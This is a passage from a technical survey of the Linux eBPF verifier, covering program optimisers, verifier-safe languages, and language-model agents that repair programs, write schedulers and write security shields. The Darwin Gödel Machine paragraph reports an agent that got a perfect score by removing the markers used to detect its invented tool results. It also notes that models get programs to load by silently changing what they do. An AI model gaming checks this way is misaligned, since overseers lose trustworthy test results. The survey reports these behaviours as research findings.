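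On average, Merlin removed 60% of the instructions from programs in the monitoring tool Sysdig, but only 7% from those in the security tool Tetragon and 6% from those in Tracee, another security tool. All the optimised programs passed the verifier on kernels from 4.15 to 6.5, and the verifier analysed 17% fewer instructions on average. However, shorter code did not always reduce the number of abstract states. For one program, the total rose by 57% on Linux 5.19 but fell by 9% on Linux 6.5.

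EPSO (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) first searches sample programs for better instruction sequences, trying candidates in order of cost. It then turns each improvement into a general rule by renaming registers and making memory offsets relative. To optimise a new program, it mostly looks up which of its 795 rules apply, and it rechecks equivalence and safety each time it applies one.

EPSO cut program size by 24% on average. It matched or beat K2 on all 19 of K2's programs and beat Merlin on 93% of the programs on which the two were compared. In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues collected rules from a fifth of Merlin's benchmark programs and applied them to the rest. The rules achieved 75% of the savings of a full search.

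Four years after K2, the verifier still rejected most candidates, so EPSO also estimates their running time from a table. Zhu and colleagues illustrate the obstacles the verifier creates with the same two rewrites as Xu and colleagues, the merged stack write and the constant stored in the context.

### Languages that compile only to acceptable programs

An optimiser starts from a program that already loads, but someone writing a new program has no such starting point. Many people write kernel extensions in small special-purpose languages, such as bpftrace for tracing. The language hides most kernel details, but its compiler can still produce code that the verifier refuses, and the user then has to find the fault in bytecode that they didn't write. Solleza, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Extension DSLs Should Be Verifier-Safe!*, argue that every valid program in such a language should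 pass the verifier. A compiler could try to achieve this in several ways:

- It could generate many candidates and load them until one passes. There are too many possible programs for this to be practical on its own.
- It could model the verifier, as K2 does. Nobody has written a full specification of the verifier's rules, so a program that passes the model can still fail in the kernel. Extracting the model mechanically from the verifier's source would avoid this, but the resulting formulas are too expensive to solve during compilation.
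- It could use the properties of the language. A small language has a limited number of basic operations that must run in the kernel, such as reading the time of a system call. The language's developers can write a tiny eBPF function for each one and test them all in advance. Everything else can run as an ordinary process outside the kernel, where the verifier's rules don't apply.

Solleza and colleagues favour using the language's properties. For example, a query might ask for the longest duration of each kind of system call in each second. In the minimal version, one eBPF function reports the start of each call, another reports its end, and an ordinary process does the matching and arithmetic. This version always loads, but it sends a lot of data out of the kernel. An optimiser could then move operations into the kernel one at a time, keeping each move that the verifier accepts. If the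 verifier refused a move, the query would be slower but would still run.

They measured how much throughput a database, RocksDB, lost while different versions of two queries observed it:

| Version | Longest duration per kind of call | Duration of every call |
|---|---|---|
| eBPF code as an expert would write it | 0.8% | 5.0% |
| bpftrace | 1.0% | 6.1%, but it dropped 95% of the events |
| Minimal functions only | 72.7% | 72.5% |
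| Operations moved into the kernel | 1.2% | 5.3% |

Solleza and colleagues composed the last version themselves from ready-made operators and left the design of the optimiser to future work. The table shows that good verifier-safe versions of these two queries exist, but it does not show that a compiler can find them.

The minimal version also works better as a fallback for some tasks than for others. A monitoring query can finish its work outside the kernel, but BMC is meant to answer requests inside the kernel. If the verifier refused everything beyond BMC's basic operations, the fallback would amount to running Memcached without BMC.

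### How much larger eBPF code is than native code

An eBPF program that loads may still be larger than it needs to be. In *Quantifying the Code-Size Overhead of eBPF JIT Compilation* (2026), Duong, Sun and Su compiled the source of seven Cilium object files both to eBPF and directly to x86 machine code. The two versions of each file stayed nearly the same size until the backend, the compiler's last stage, where it chooses instructions and where all seven eBPF versions grew larger than the native ones.

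The eBPF instruction set causes part of the gap. It has no one-byte comparison, so comparing a byte takes three machine instructions instead of one. It also has fewer registers, so programs move more values to and from the stack. The rest of the gap exists because the eBPF backend lacks some optimisations. Copying a 16-byte IPv6 address takes four instructions in native code and more than 40 in eBPF, because the compiler moves it one byte at a time. Merlin's alignment rule removes similar byte-by-byte code.

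The verifier inserts instructions, such as bounds checks in map lookups, but Duong and colleagues turned these off to make the comparison fair. Cilium also contains hand-written assembly to satisfy the verifier, so they added code of the same size to the native version. The gap they measured therefore includes neither overhead. False rejections also make some compiler optimisations harder to use. This may explain why the backend lacks some of them, but the comparison does not separate this effect from work that compiler developers haven't done. The verifier also makes programs smaller by removing code that can never run.

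Duong and colleagues could not measure running time, because the native version can't be loaded into the kernel. APNIC timed a single operation, copying 1 kilobyte, which took 340 nanoseconds in an eBPF program and 32 nanoseconds in a kernel module. APNIC attributes the difference to the just-in-time compiler, but that compiler translates bytecode almost one for one, so the bytecode may be partly responsible.

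### What a refusal costs a machine

K2 took about two milliseconds to try each candidate for `xdp_fwd`. At that speed it would try about 1.7 million programs in an hour. Most of them fail, but the failures use only computing time, while a person can lose hours to one false rejection, as the sched_ext developer did with `array[x]`. K2 is this fast partly because it checks candidates itself, but even if the kernel's verifier took a tenth of a second for each one, a generator could make 36,000 attempts in an hour.

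A generator still can't use programs that the verifier falsely rejects, so if the fastest version is among them, the user gets a slower one. The search can also take a lot of computation, as the two days for `xdp-balancer` show, and all of it is wasted if the search finds no acceptable program.

A checker's mistakes also matter more when a tool can try many programs quickly. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one in a million of the unsafe programs it checks. A team that submits a thousand unsafe programs by accident has a 0.1% chance of getting one accepted, while a search that submits ten million should expect about ten. The search may then rank those ten above safe programs, since leaving out a necessary check usually makes a program shorter. Tools that search for certificates run the same risk.

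K2 has some protection against this. Each program must be equivalent to an original that the verifier accepted, and the kernel's verdict does not guide the search, so it cannot steer the search towards the kernel's mistakes. The search can still exploit gaps in K2's own model, which leaves out other threads that use the same map. Two programs can therefore be equivalent under the model but behave differently when several processors update one entry. A generator that writes new programs has no original to match, so it depends more on its checker.

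### Programs that rewrite themselves

The choice between proving and testing also arises for programs that change their own code. Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for improvements. It starts with axioms about its hardware, its code, its environment and its goal, and searches systematically for proofs. It makes a change only after it has proved that

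$$u(\text{switch now}) > u(\text{keep searching}),$$

where $u$ is the expected value of its future results. A Gödel machine therefore treats its own improvements as a conservative checker treats programs. It refuses every change that it cannot prove useful, and by Gödel's incompleteness theorem some true statements have no proof from its axioms. When it misses a useful change, it loses the time spent looking for a proof and all the benefit that the change would have brought. More attempts don't help if no proof exists.

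Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the requirement of proof in *Darwin Gödel Machine* because "proving that most changes are net beneficial is impossible in practice". Their system is a coding agent (a language model with tools for editing and running code) that modifies its own source code. They test each new version on programming tasks. On SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, the agent's score rose from 20% to 50%.

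A change that fails these tests wastes the computation used to write and evaluate it. The system also keeps an archive of versions that can still edit code, including some with lower scores, and later changes can start from any of them. A poor version can therefore lead to a better one, as unsafe programs can in K2's search.

Tests can also accept a harmful change. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues wanted the agent to stop inventing the results of tools it had not run. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers they used to detect invented results.

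## Language models repairing rejected programs

A language model either writes an eBPF program from an English description or repairs one that has never run in the kernel, so unlike K2, it usually has no accepted original to compare its candidates with. The verifier checks only whether the result is safe.

### Kgent: returning the errors to the model

Kgent, presented at a workshop in 2024, was an early system for writing eBPF programs with a language model. *Kernel Extensions Large Language Model Agent*, by Zheng, Yang and colleagues, reports that ChatGPT without such a system invented helper functions, chose the wrong hook and ran into the verifier's limits. One program passed the compiler and the verifier but ignored IPv6 and got the byte order of port numbers wrong. Packets carry the high byte of a port number first, while x86 processors expect the low byte first, so a program that skips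 the conversion reads port 80 as 20480 without breaking any of the verifier's rules.

Kgent first searches a database for example programs that resemble the request, and for descriptions of hooks and helper functions. GPT-4 wrote those descriptions once, in advance, from the kernel's source code. The model then writes a candidate program, and Kgent runs tools such as clang and bpftrace on it. If a tool reports an error, Kgent adds the error to the prompt and the model tries again.

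A second loop checks whether the program does what was requested. A language model turns the request into conditions that must hold before and after the program runs, and SeaHorn, an automatic program checker, tests whether the candidate satisfies them. If it fails, that result also goes back to the model.

*KEN* (2023), a preprint that uses Kgent's earlier name, reports correct programs for 80% of requests, 2.67 times the rate of a model without the loops (about 30%). Kgent also rarely passed a program that a person then found to be wrong. The 80% seems to apply to short bpftrace scripts. In September 2023, Zheng and colleagues measured a success rate of 37.5% when GPT-4 wrote C programs for libbpf with feedback, on programs of under 100 lines.

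They also warn that the checks may not cover all of a program's behaviour. The model writes both the program and the conditions, so it can omit the same case from both. If neither covers IPv6, SeaHorn will not flag the omission.

### The UDP header that became a number

Feedback helps only if the model can use it, and the verifier's final message often names the wrong place to look. One of the 235 rejected programs that Yusheng Zheng, Kgent's first author, later collected with other colleagues is the one that reads a UDP port number after either an IPv4 or an IPv6 header. Simplified, it does this:

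```
if (ip4)  udp = ip4 + 20;
else      udp = ip6 + 40;
if (udp + 8 > end)
    return;
port = the two bytes at udp + 2;
```

The 20 and 40 are the lengths of the IPv4 and IPv6 headers, and a UDP header has 8 bytes. The source checks `udp` against the packet's end and then reads through it, as the verifier requires. Clang merges the two branches so that one check and one read serve both, with the pointer in register r5. The verifier's log contains two different records of r5 at the read:

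| Point in the log | r5 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| earlier | packet pointer, offset 34, 42 bytes shown | accepted |
| later | the number 40 | refused |

The first record is consistent with an IPv4 packet, which has 14 bytes of Ethernet header and 20 of IPv4 header. The developer sees only the second record, reported as the error "invalid mem access 'scalar'" on the last line of the source. Another bounds check there would not help, because comparing a plain number with the packet's end proves nothing about the packet.

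*Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* introduces bpfix, a tool that reads this log and works backwards from the final message. It matches that message to the kind of fact the verifier needed, here that r5 is a packet pointer. It then searches the recorded states for the points where the fact first held, where it stopped holding and where the verifier needed it. It reports the change from packet pointer to number, marks the bounds check and the read in the source, and attributes the loss to the compiler with medium confidence. It suggests using the pointer that passed the check, or deriving it again and repeating the check. If the fact never held, bpfix suggests adding what is missing, such as a null check.

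Adding the length of an IPv6 header to a null `ip6` gives 40, so the verifier was probably following a path on which the program had found neither header. If so, the two records belong to different paths, and no instruction turned a pointer into a number. If earlier code returns for every packet that is neither IPv4 nor IPv6, this path is impossible and the refusal is false. Otherwise the program would read from address 42, and the refusal is right. bpfix's advice could lead to a good repair in either case, but a model or a person would need to see the earlier code to know whether the refusal is false.

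### Seventy-five repair tasks

To measure whether such reports help, Zheng, Ji and colleagues built a benchmark of 75 rejected programs. They wrote 40 around a particular fact that the verifier needs and cut the other 35 down from open-source projects, including Cilium. The model receives the program and either the raw verifier log or bpfix's report, then writes a repaired version. The repair counts only if it loads, passes a functional test and passes a further test that it preserves the meaning of the source. None of these tests depends on bpfix.

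They tested three models. Qwen3.6 27B, with 27 billion parameters, was the main one. They also ran GLM 5.2 through a hosted service, and the small Qwen2.5 3B. None was a closed model from a leading American laboratory, so the scores say little about what Claude or GPT models would have achieved. The number of tasks repaired, out of 75, was:

| Model | Raw log, first attempt | bpfix, first attempt | Raw log, one retry | bpfix, one retry |
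|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 22 | 38 | 30 | 44 |
| GLM 5.2 | 28 | 38 | 47 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0 | 8 | not reported | 10 |

Before its retry, the model was told how its first attempt had failed. The GLM 5.2 result, "52 against 47", leaves unclear which score belongs to which input. The table assigns 52 to bpfix because Zheng, Ji and colleagues state that every model gained from it.

Qwen3.6 made more repairs in one attempt with bpfix's report (38) than in two attempts with the raw log (30). For GLM 5.2, the retry helped more, with 47 repairs in two attempts with the raw log against 38 in one attempt with bpfix. Allowing a retry also halved bpfix's advantage for GLM 5.2, from ten tasks to five. The remaining difference could be chance. Even if bpfix had turned five failures into repairs and spoiled none, a split that one-sided, in either direction, would occur by chance one time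 in sixteen. An agent that can try many times may therefore gain less from a better report than these first-attempt scores suggest, though the report would still save attempts.

The failures at the first attempt show what happened to the other programs:

| Model and input | Did not load | Loaded, failed the functional test | Loaded, changed the meaning | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B, raw log | 22 | 9 | 22 | 22 |
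| Qwen3.6 27B, bpfix | 11 | 10 | 16 | 38 |
| GLM 5.2, raw log | 11 | 11 | 25 | 28 |
| GLM 5.2, bpfix | 6 | 9 | 22 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, raw log | 72 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, bpfix | 53 | 6 | 8 | 8 |

The first column includes the few programs that did not compile and three cases in which the raw log was too long for Qwen2.5 3B to process.

With the raw log, GLM 5.2 got 64 of the 75 programs past the verifier, but 36 of those were wrong. Its success rate was 85% counting every program that loaded, but 37% counting only correct ones. With bpfix, 69 programs loaded and 31 of those were wrong. For the two larger models, bpfix's report roughly halved the failures to load but hardly affected failures on the functional test, which depends on what the program should compute.

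A model can get a rejected program to load by changing what it does. It could make the UDP program load by returning early for every IPv6 packet, or by deleting the read and setting the port to 0. Both versions are safe, so the verifier would accept them. Someone repairing a falsely rejected program by hand can make the same mistake, but usually knows what the program is for.

### Stronger models and the kernel's new error reports

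Kernel developers have started to treat coding agents as users of the verifier. *BPF in the Agentic Era*, an LWN article from June 2026, reports Starovoitov's view that agents work best in tight feedback loops, where they write code, see errors and fix them. He called the verifier's errors "insane". Testing a change can also require booting a virtual machine, which slows each iteration.

Dwivedi gives a similar reason for redesigning the error reports. He writes that hard-to-read errors slow down agents, which otherwise work much faster than people. The kernel now does the same job as bpfix for selected errors, but it records the relevant events during verification instead of reconstructing them from the log.

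In one of his examples, the old message is the same as for the UDP program, but the mistake is real. The program takes a pointer into a packet, checks it against the packet's end, calls a function that may move the packet in memory, and then writes through the old pointer. The new report lists the line where the register became a packet pointer, the branch taken at the check, and the call that invalidated the pointer. Its suggested fix is to load and check the pointer again.

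Dwivedi tested the reports on 15 model settings, which included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with different amounts of reasoning. Each setting received 20 rejected programs from the kernel's test suite, once with the old log and once with the new report. The models could not run anything. Their answers were graded from 0 to 4, where 4 means that the model identified the cause and gave a fix that a programmer could apply. According to the *History log of /linux/kernel/bpf/diagnostics.h*, the share of answers with the top grade rose from 72.1% to 82.2%. It rose for 12 of the 15 settings, stayed level for two and fell for one:

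| Setting | Top grade, old log | Top grade, new report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, high reasoning | 70% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 79% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 60% | 79% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, high reasoning | 85% | 80% |

One answer changes a setting's score by about five points, so the ranking of the models means little. The new reports also reduced the cost per answer by 14% and the time by 15%, although the prompts were longer. If answers with a grade of 3 also count as successes, the success rate was 97.3% with the old log and 97.0% with the new report.

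The 97% result comes from grading written proposals, so it does not show that strong models can repair 97% of rejected programs. The benchmark of 75 tasks loaded and ran the repairs, and most of GLM 5.2's attempts failed there. Many programs in the kernel's test suite are short and contain one deliberate mistake, which is easier to find than a false rejection in a large program. Dwivedi removed comments that gave away the answer, but the models may also have seen these public tests in training. Two of the 20 cases were programs that exceeded the verifier's limits, and he dropped the new reports for such cases before the patches were merged. He noted that the evaluation needed to be repeated.

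### Heimdall: programs that load and are still wrong

*HEIMDALL* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) tests strong models more strictly by having agents translate C programs into Rust with Aya. Unlike Rex, Aya produces ordinary eBPF bytecode, which the verifier still checks. Aya's safe interfaces add source-level checks. For example, the function that fetches the current command's name returns a complete array, so the programmer cannot pass a wrong length.

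They compared agents built on four closed models, first working alone and then with Heimdall's checks. An agent working alone could read files, write scripts and keep trying until it had a program that compiled and that it believed to be equivalent. Heimdall adds these steps:

1. It compiles the translation and loads it into the kernel, and returns any errors to the model.
2. It searches the Rust source for patterns that avoid Aya's safe interfaces.
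3. It follows all paths through the bytecode of both versions and, like K2, asks a solver for an input on which they differ, here in the values they return, the data they store in maps or the events they report.
4. If the solver finds one, a language model decides whether the translation is wrong or the C original has a bug. A wrong translation goes back for repair, and a suspected bug goes to a developer.

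On 51 programs, the number of translations that passed each check was:

| Model | Setting | Loads | Uses the safe interfaces | Equivalent | Passes all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | alone | 39 | 21 | 10 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | alone | 49 | 18 | 11 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | alone | 47 | 23 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | alone | 36 | 19 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | with Heimdall | 51 | 50 | 49 | 49 |
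| Claude Opus 4.6 | with Heimdall | 51 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | with Heimdall | 51 | 44 | 36 | 35 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | with Heimdall | 51 | 45 | 44 | 40 |

Working alone, Opus 4.6 got 49 of 51 programs past the verifier, but only six passed every check. The verifier was a small obstacle partly because it had already accepted each C original, so the agent could copy a working structure. It would probably reject a model's programs more often if they were large and written from scratch.

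Every model produced programs that the verifier accepted but that bypassed Aya's safe interfaces. Some programs turned a helper's number directly into a function pointer, which allows the same unchecked calls as in C. Others ignored the result of a read that can fail. The most common fault involved settings that a user chooses before the program starts, such as which process to trace. Aya has a typed interface for these, but the models often declared an ordinary variable and read it with a low-level instruction. The program can then silently use the value from compilation instead of the user's choice. In other cases, ordinary processes could change the setting in memory while the program ran.

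The agents working alone could not consult Heimdall's rules, which partly explains their low score for safe interfaces. Their failures on the equivalence check are harder to excuse. In the largest group, 36% of these failures, the program stored a wrong value in a map. In another 27%, it kept data in a map where the original used a global variable, or the reverse. Such a program may compute the same thing, but it breaks a user program that looks for the data in the old place.

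The same feedback worked less well when a fixed script passed it to the model and the model could only write the next version. In that setup, Opus 4.6 passed all checks on 28 programs, compared with 50 as an agent, and Sonnet 4.6 on 23, compared with 49. As agents, the models could read Aya's source, inspect the bytecode and look at earlier translations. GPT-5.4 gained much less from working as an agent, going from 32 programs to 35, because it tended to give up early.

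Dasu and colleagues then ran Opus 4.6 with Heimdall on 115 programs and proved 109 translations equivalent, at an average of $3.04 and 18 minutes each. For those 109 programs, the agents loaded code into the kernel 178 times and ran the equivalence checker 438 times, so most of the iteration went into getting the behaviour right. The Rust bytecode was on average 2.9 times as large as the C version. In a test of ten programs, nine Rust versions took between 1.09 and 1.89 times as long to run as the C versions.

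Programs written by people can also pass the verifier and misbehave. Heimdall found nine bugs in the C originals, and developers have fixed eight of them. One bug is in BMC, whose programs for outgoing packets return the code 2 when they exit early. That code means "pass the packet on" at the hook for incoming packets but "drop it" at the hook for outgoing packets. The verifier accepts 2 there, and a test confirmed that BMC drops packets that are too short. Katran used `=` instead of `==` in a comparison, so it overwrote a stored protocol number instead of checking it.

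A more serious bug was in `bashreadline`, a tool that reports each command typed into a shell. It sends an 84-byte record but fills only the part that the command needs. The rest holds old data from the kernel's stack, which Dasu and colleagues used to work out the kernel's memory address. Linux randomises this address at each boot to hinder attackers. The verifier normally forbids reading unwritten stack bytes but allows it for programs loaded with tracing privileges.

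Heimdall's proofs cover only part of a program's possible behaviour. They assume that every helper call succeeds and that unwritten memory contains zeros, because otherwise a Rust version that handles failures properly would count as different from a C version that ignores them. The proofs can therefore miss errors in the code that handles failed helper calls. The solver also runs out of time or memory on large programs. BMC is one of six programs without a complete proof because this happened on some of its parts, as it had when the verifier checked the original design.

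## SchedCP and Shirudo, where AI agents write kernel code

The agents that Heimdall checked had a C original to match, but no original exists for a new CPU scheduler or a filter against a newly disclosed attack. In SchedCP and Shirudo, agents write such programs, and the verifier is one of several checks. SchedCP chooses, tunes and writes schedulers for Linux. Shirudo, a project of OpenAI and the network-equipment company Cisco, loads small programs that block an attack until administrators can install the permanent fix.

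### A safe program that starves a task

A scheduler decides which task runs on which processor core, and for how long. Since Linux 6.12, the sched_ext interface has let eBPF programs make these decisions. The kernel calls the program whenever a task becomes ready to run, and again when a core needs its next task. Suppose the program picks the next task like this:

```
next = first task in the interactive queue;
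if (there is none)
    next = first task in the batch queue;
```

The verifier has no reason to refuse this, because every call ends quickly and touches only permitted memory. But if interactive tasks arrive fast enough to keep their queue full, the batch tasks never run. Checking that each call ends doesn't rule out this starvation, which builds up over thousands of calls. Starvation also depends on the load, so the same program does no harm on a mostly idle machine.

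The kernel handles the worst cases at run time. A watchdog in sched_ext looks for tasks that are ready to run but have waited longer than a limit, which is 30 seconds unless the scheduler's author sets a shorter one. If it finds one, the kernel removes the eBPF scheduler and returns all tasks to Linux's default scheduler, EEVDF (Earliest Eligible Virtual Deadline First). The kernel does the same after certain errors, such as sending a task to a core that doesn't exist. Stopping a scheduler does much less harm than stopping a cache or a traffic counter, because a scheduler rarely holds data needed afterwards.

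However, a scheduler that lets a web server run for one millisecond every 20 seconds never triggers the 30-second watchdog, even though most of the server's clients give up before it runs again.

### From workload to running scheduler

SchedCP adds gates for the faults that the verifier and the watchdog both miss. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Agentic OS*, divide the work among four agents built on Anthropic's Claude Code, a coding agent:

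1. An observation agent studies the workload. For a kernel build it reads the source tree, runs the build and counts processor events. It then writes a description in English: many short parallel processes that depend on each other, with the total time to be kept low.
2. A planning agent searches a library of schedulers for one that fits the description. If it finds a good match, it only sets the parameters. For a partial match it patches the code, and if nothing fits it writes a new scheduler from building blocks.
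3. An execution agent submits the result to the kernel's verifier and then to a second static checker, which Zheng and colleagues adapted from PREVAIL to look for starvation and unfairness.
4. SchedCP compiles the scheduler and runs it in a small virtual machine, where it has to pass tests of correctness and speed.
5. SchedCP then issues a signed token for a limited trial deployment. If performance drops, a circuit breaker puts the last good scheduler back.
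6. A learning agent records in the library what worked and what failed.

The agents don't need administrator rights, because SchedCP loads the schedulers. When a scheduler fails a check, the execution agent gets the result and revises the code. How well it can do that depends on how specific the error messages are. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* reports that for 47% of the rejections it covers, the kernel's error code was only the general one for an invalid argument.

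Zheng and colleagues don't explain how the second checker recognises starvation or how often it caught any. Starvation is hard to detect from code alone. A checker could flag every program that serves one queue only when another is empty, but it would then refuse such programs even on machines where the queue served first never fills up, adding to the verifier's false rejections.

They also don't mention any scheduler design that the verifier ruled out. Many refusals probably go unseen because the schedulers in the library already load, as Heimdall's C originals did.

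### What the 1.79-fold speed-up measures

Zheng and colleagues tested SchedCP with Claude Opus 4 on two machines and averaged three runs of each case. In the first two tests the agents chose and configured schedulers that people had written:

| Test | EEVDF | Agent's first choice | After three more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a minimal Linux kernel | 13.57 s | 8.31 s | about 7.6 s |
| schbench, delay that 99% of wake-ups stay under | 40.3 ms | 46.1 ms | 19.1 ms |
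| schbench, requests per second | 910 | 741 | 1,452 |

The 1.79-fold speed-up is for the kernel build, relative to EEVDF. Most of it came from the agent's first choice of scheduler, `scx_rusty`. Switching later to `scx_layered` made the build about 10% faster than it was with `scx_rusty`. The result is evidence that an agent can pick a suitable scheduler from a library, but it doesn't measure how well agents write them.

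On schbench, a scheduler benchmark, the first choice was worse than the default on both measures. Only measurement can show whether a safe and fair scheduler slows a machine down.

In a third test, agents did write schedulers, for eight batch workloads. Each workload had 40 parallel tasks, 39 of them short and one much longer. The agent recognised the pattern every time and wrote a scheduler that runs the longest task first, which cut the total time by 20% on average. As a hypothetical example, suppose there are eight cores, the short tasks take 1 second each and the long one takes 10. EEVDF shares the cores evenly, so after 5 seconds all the short tasks are done, but the long one has run for only 1 second and needs 9 more, for a total of 14 seconds. If the long task starts first and keeps its core, the other seven cores finish the short tasks within 6 seconds and the whole workload takes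 10.

On a desktop machine the same rule would be a fault, because eight long video exports could occupy every core while the short task that redraws a window waits. A checker for unfairness would therefore have to know what the scheduler is for, which SchedCP gets from the agent's own description of the workload. The smaller Claude Sonnet model failed to classify the workloads that Opus classified correctly, so this description can be wrong.

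The 13-fold saving has a weaker baseline. Zheng and colleagues gave Claude Code an empty folder and full rights, and asked it to write a scheduler that runs tasks in order of arrival. One attempt in three succeeded, taking 33 minutes, 221 calls to the model and more than 15 iterations, at a cost of $6. They estimate that an expert could do the task in five minutes. With SchedCP the time fell to 2.5 minutes and the cost to $0.50, but these figures are per iteration, and 33 minutes over 15 iterations is 2.2 minutes each. If "iteration" means the same thing in both cases, SchedCP saved no time per iteration. SchedCP's figures more likely cover one complete round of producing a scheduler, but a fair comparison would have given both systems the same task and reported the total for each.

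The agent's cost matters because the savings from a custom scheduler have to cover it. In Zheng and colleagues' example, making a 10-hour job on a $2-an-hour machine 20% cheaper saves $4, which covers $0.45 of model calls but not $6. At the same hourly price, the six seconds saved on the small kernel build are worth a third of a cent, so it takes about 150 builds to recover the $0.50 cost of one iteration.

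### How many generated programs load

Zheng and colleagues report that the agents ended up with a working scheduler or configuration in every experiment. They don't count the versions that failed along the way, so there is no load-failure rate for SchedCP. Of the two unaided attempts that failed, one ended in pseudo-code and the other in a tool that traces schedulers, so neither produced a scheduler for the verifier to refuse.

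*Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (2025) describes PolicySmith, a system in which a language model writes rules for congestion control, which sets how much data a TCP sender may have in transit. Of 100 candidates, 63 passed the verifier at the first attempt and another 19 passed after the model had seen the error output. The other 18 never loaded. When the task was managing a cache outside the kernel, 92% of candidates compiled at the first attempt. The verifier can't account for all of this 29-point gap, because kernel code is harder to write and the failures may include compiler errors.

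The verifier also shaped PolicySmith's design. A congestion-control algorithm normally consists of five functions compiled into the kernel. PolicySmith instead attaches the model's code to one of them, `cong_control`, as an eBPF program that writes its decision to a map. The verifier therefore checks every candidate before it runs.

Sending errors back to the model can itself cause refusals. *MorphSched* (2026), which describes a later system for writing sched_ext schedulers, calls this problem "defensive accumulation". The model adds another check at each repair until the program exceeds the verifier's bounds. MorphSched therefore searches a graph of versions instead of always repairing the latest one. The paper reports that the generated schedulers beat EEVDF by 26.5% on average, on the main measure for the foreground workload. A foreground gain can harm background tasks, so that average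 alone doesn't show whether a scheduler is fair.

In some of these uses, a program that the verifier refuses can't be replaced by a slower one outside the kernel. *IteRate* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes programs that choose the transmission rate for Wi-Fi frames. The program has to choose within microseconds of the previous frame, and an ordinary process can't respond that fast.

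### Copy Fail and the idea of a shield

Shirudo's developers run code in the kernel for a different reason, to protect machines that they can't restart yet. In *How Cloudflare responded to the “Copy Fail” Linux vulnerability*, Arges, Zaman and Islam describe a flaw that became public on 29 April 2026. An ordinary process can ask the kernel to encrypt data through a special kind of socket called AF_ALG. For one cipher, the kernel wrote four bytes past the end of the output area. An attacker could make those bytes land in the kernel's cached copy of a file, such as a program that runs with administrator rights, and so change that file for every user.

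Cloudflare, which runs servers in 330 cities, restarts its edge machines on a four-week cycle. It blocked the attack sooner with an eBPF program, but that still took 26 to 30 hours to cover the whole fleet, according to *shirudo*, slides by Fastabend, Borkmann and Mutsuzaki for the Linux Plumbers Conference in October 2026. They argue that companies designed such cycles for slow human attackers, and they want protection in place within hours.

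Shirudo's protective programs are called shields. A shield for Copy Fail can refuse to create the sockets that the attack needs, but this also stops every legitimate program that uses them for encryption. Fastabend and colleagues point out that the attack only becomes visible much deeper in the kernel. The shield can't block it there, because an eBPF program may observe most kernel functions but may change the results of only the few that kernel developers have opened for this purpose. An earlier report of a talk by Fastabend, *Shielding running kernels against exploits with BPF*, also states that the technique will not be fully effective unless the kernel gains more hooks.

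### Detectors for 489 vulnerabilities

In *shirudo*, Borkmann and Fastabend (2026) see an agent as the natural author of shields, working in a close loop with the operator. They say in the abstract that they deliberately left out a configuration language because agents work far better with code. Solleza and colleagues take the opposite approach and want small languages in which every valid program loads. Shirudo's agents have more freedom, but some of their programs fail.

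Fastabend and colleagues had models write detectors, which only notice an attack, for 489 serious and reproducible vulnerabilities from June to September 2026:

| Outcome | Count |
|---|---|
| Loaded, and passed a health check and a test with the exploit | 317 |
| Needed a kernel module that was missing | 89 |
| Refused by the verifier, unresolved | 34 |
| Hook missing, or merged into another function by the compiler | 22 |
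| No program generated | 20 |
| Refused when attaching | 7 |

If the verifier judged only the 317 and the 34, it refused about 10% of them. Collections of rejected programs can't be used to calculate such a rate because they leave out accepted programs. The rate for first attempts was probably higher, since "unresolved" implies that the models fixed other refusals first. Fastabend and colleagues don't say how many of the 34 were safe, so the 10% is not a rate of false rejection.

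Blocking an attack turned out to be much harder than detecting it. At the time of the talk, 30 of the shields had been verified as mitigations, and it was not yet known how many more of the 317 detectors could be turned into shields. A detector can run wherever the attack is visible, but a shield has to run where it is allowed to block an operation. That point often comes far earlier, and blocking there also stops legitimate operations. Fastabend and colleagues write that people have to judge whether the protection is worth the side effects.

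### The gates around a shield

A shield that an agent has written passes several gates before it protects a machine:

| Gate | What it establishes | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Trial against the exploit and real workloads | The shield stops the known attack, and operators see what else it would have blocked | Variants of the attack, and requests that don't occur during the trial |
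| Operator's approval | A person accepts the side effects | Anything the operator overlooks |
| Signature | An authorised key signed this exact package | A mistake that an authorised person signed |
| Verifier | The program is memory-safe and terminates | A safe program that blocks the wrong requests |

The main risk of the Copy Fail shield is that a customer's encryption software stops working, and the last two gates don't test for that. The shield needs only a few safe instructions to refuse a socket, so the verifier accepts them, and the signature is valid whether or not the software still works. Only the trial and the operator can catch the failure.

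A loader normally adapts an eBPF program's bytecode to the running kernel before the verifier sees it, and any change would invalidate a signature made beforehand. Shirudo therefore signs a small eBPF program that does the loading inside the kernel, along with the data that program carries. *BPF signing*, in the Linux kernel documentation, stresses that a signature replaces neither the permission checks nor the verifier.

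After start-up, Shirudo lets the kernel accept eBPF programs only through such signed loaders, even from an administrator. It also records each load and removal in the machine's Trusted Platform Module, a security chip. If the record doesn't match when the next operation begins, Shirudo refuses to load anything and treats the machine as compromised.

Several gates help less if they miss the same errors. In the workflow that Fastabend and colleagues describe, the agent writes the shield and test cases, so a misunderstanding of the flaw could affect both, as with Kgent's programs and conditions. Suppose that tests miss one bad shield in ten, and operators also miss one in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, one bad shield in a hundred gets through, but if operators approve whatever passes the tests, one in ten does.

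Trials also take time, which an operator lacks during an attack. If a shield would block one legitimate request in a million, a trial over 100,000 requests has about a 10% chance of revealing the problem. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3 million requests, and a service with 100 requests a second needs more than eight hours to receive that many.

### Java4Shell

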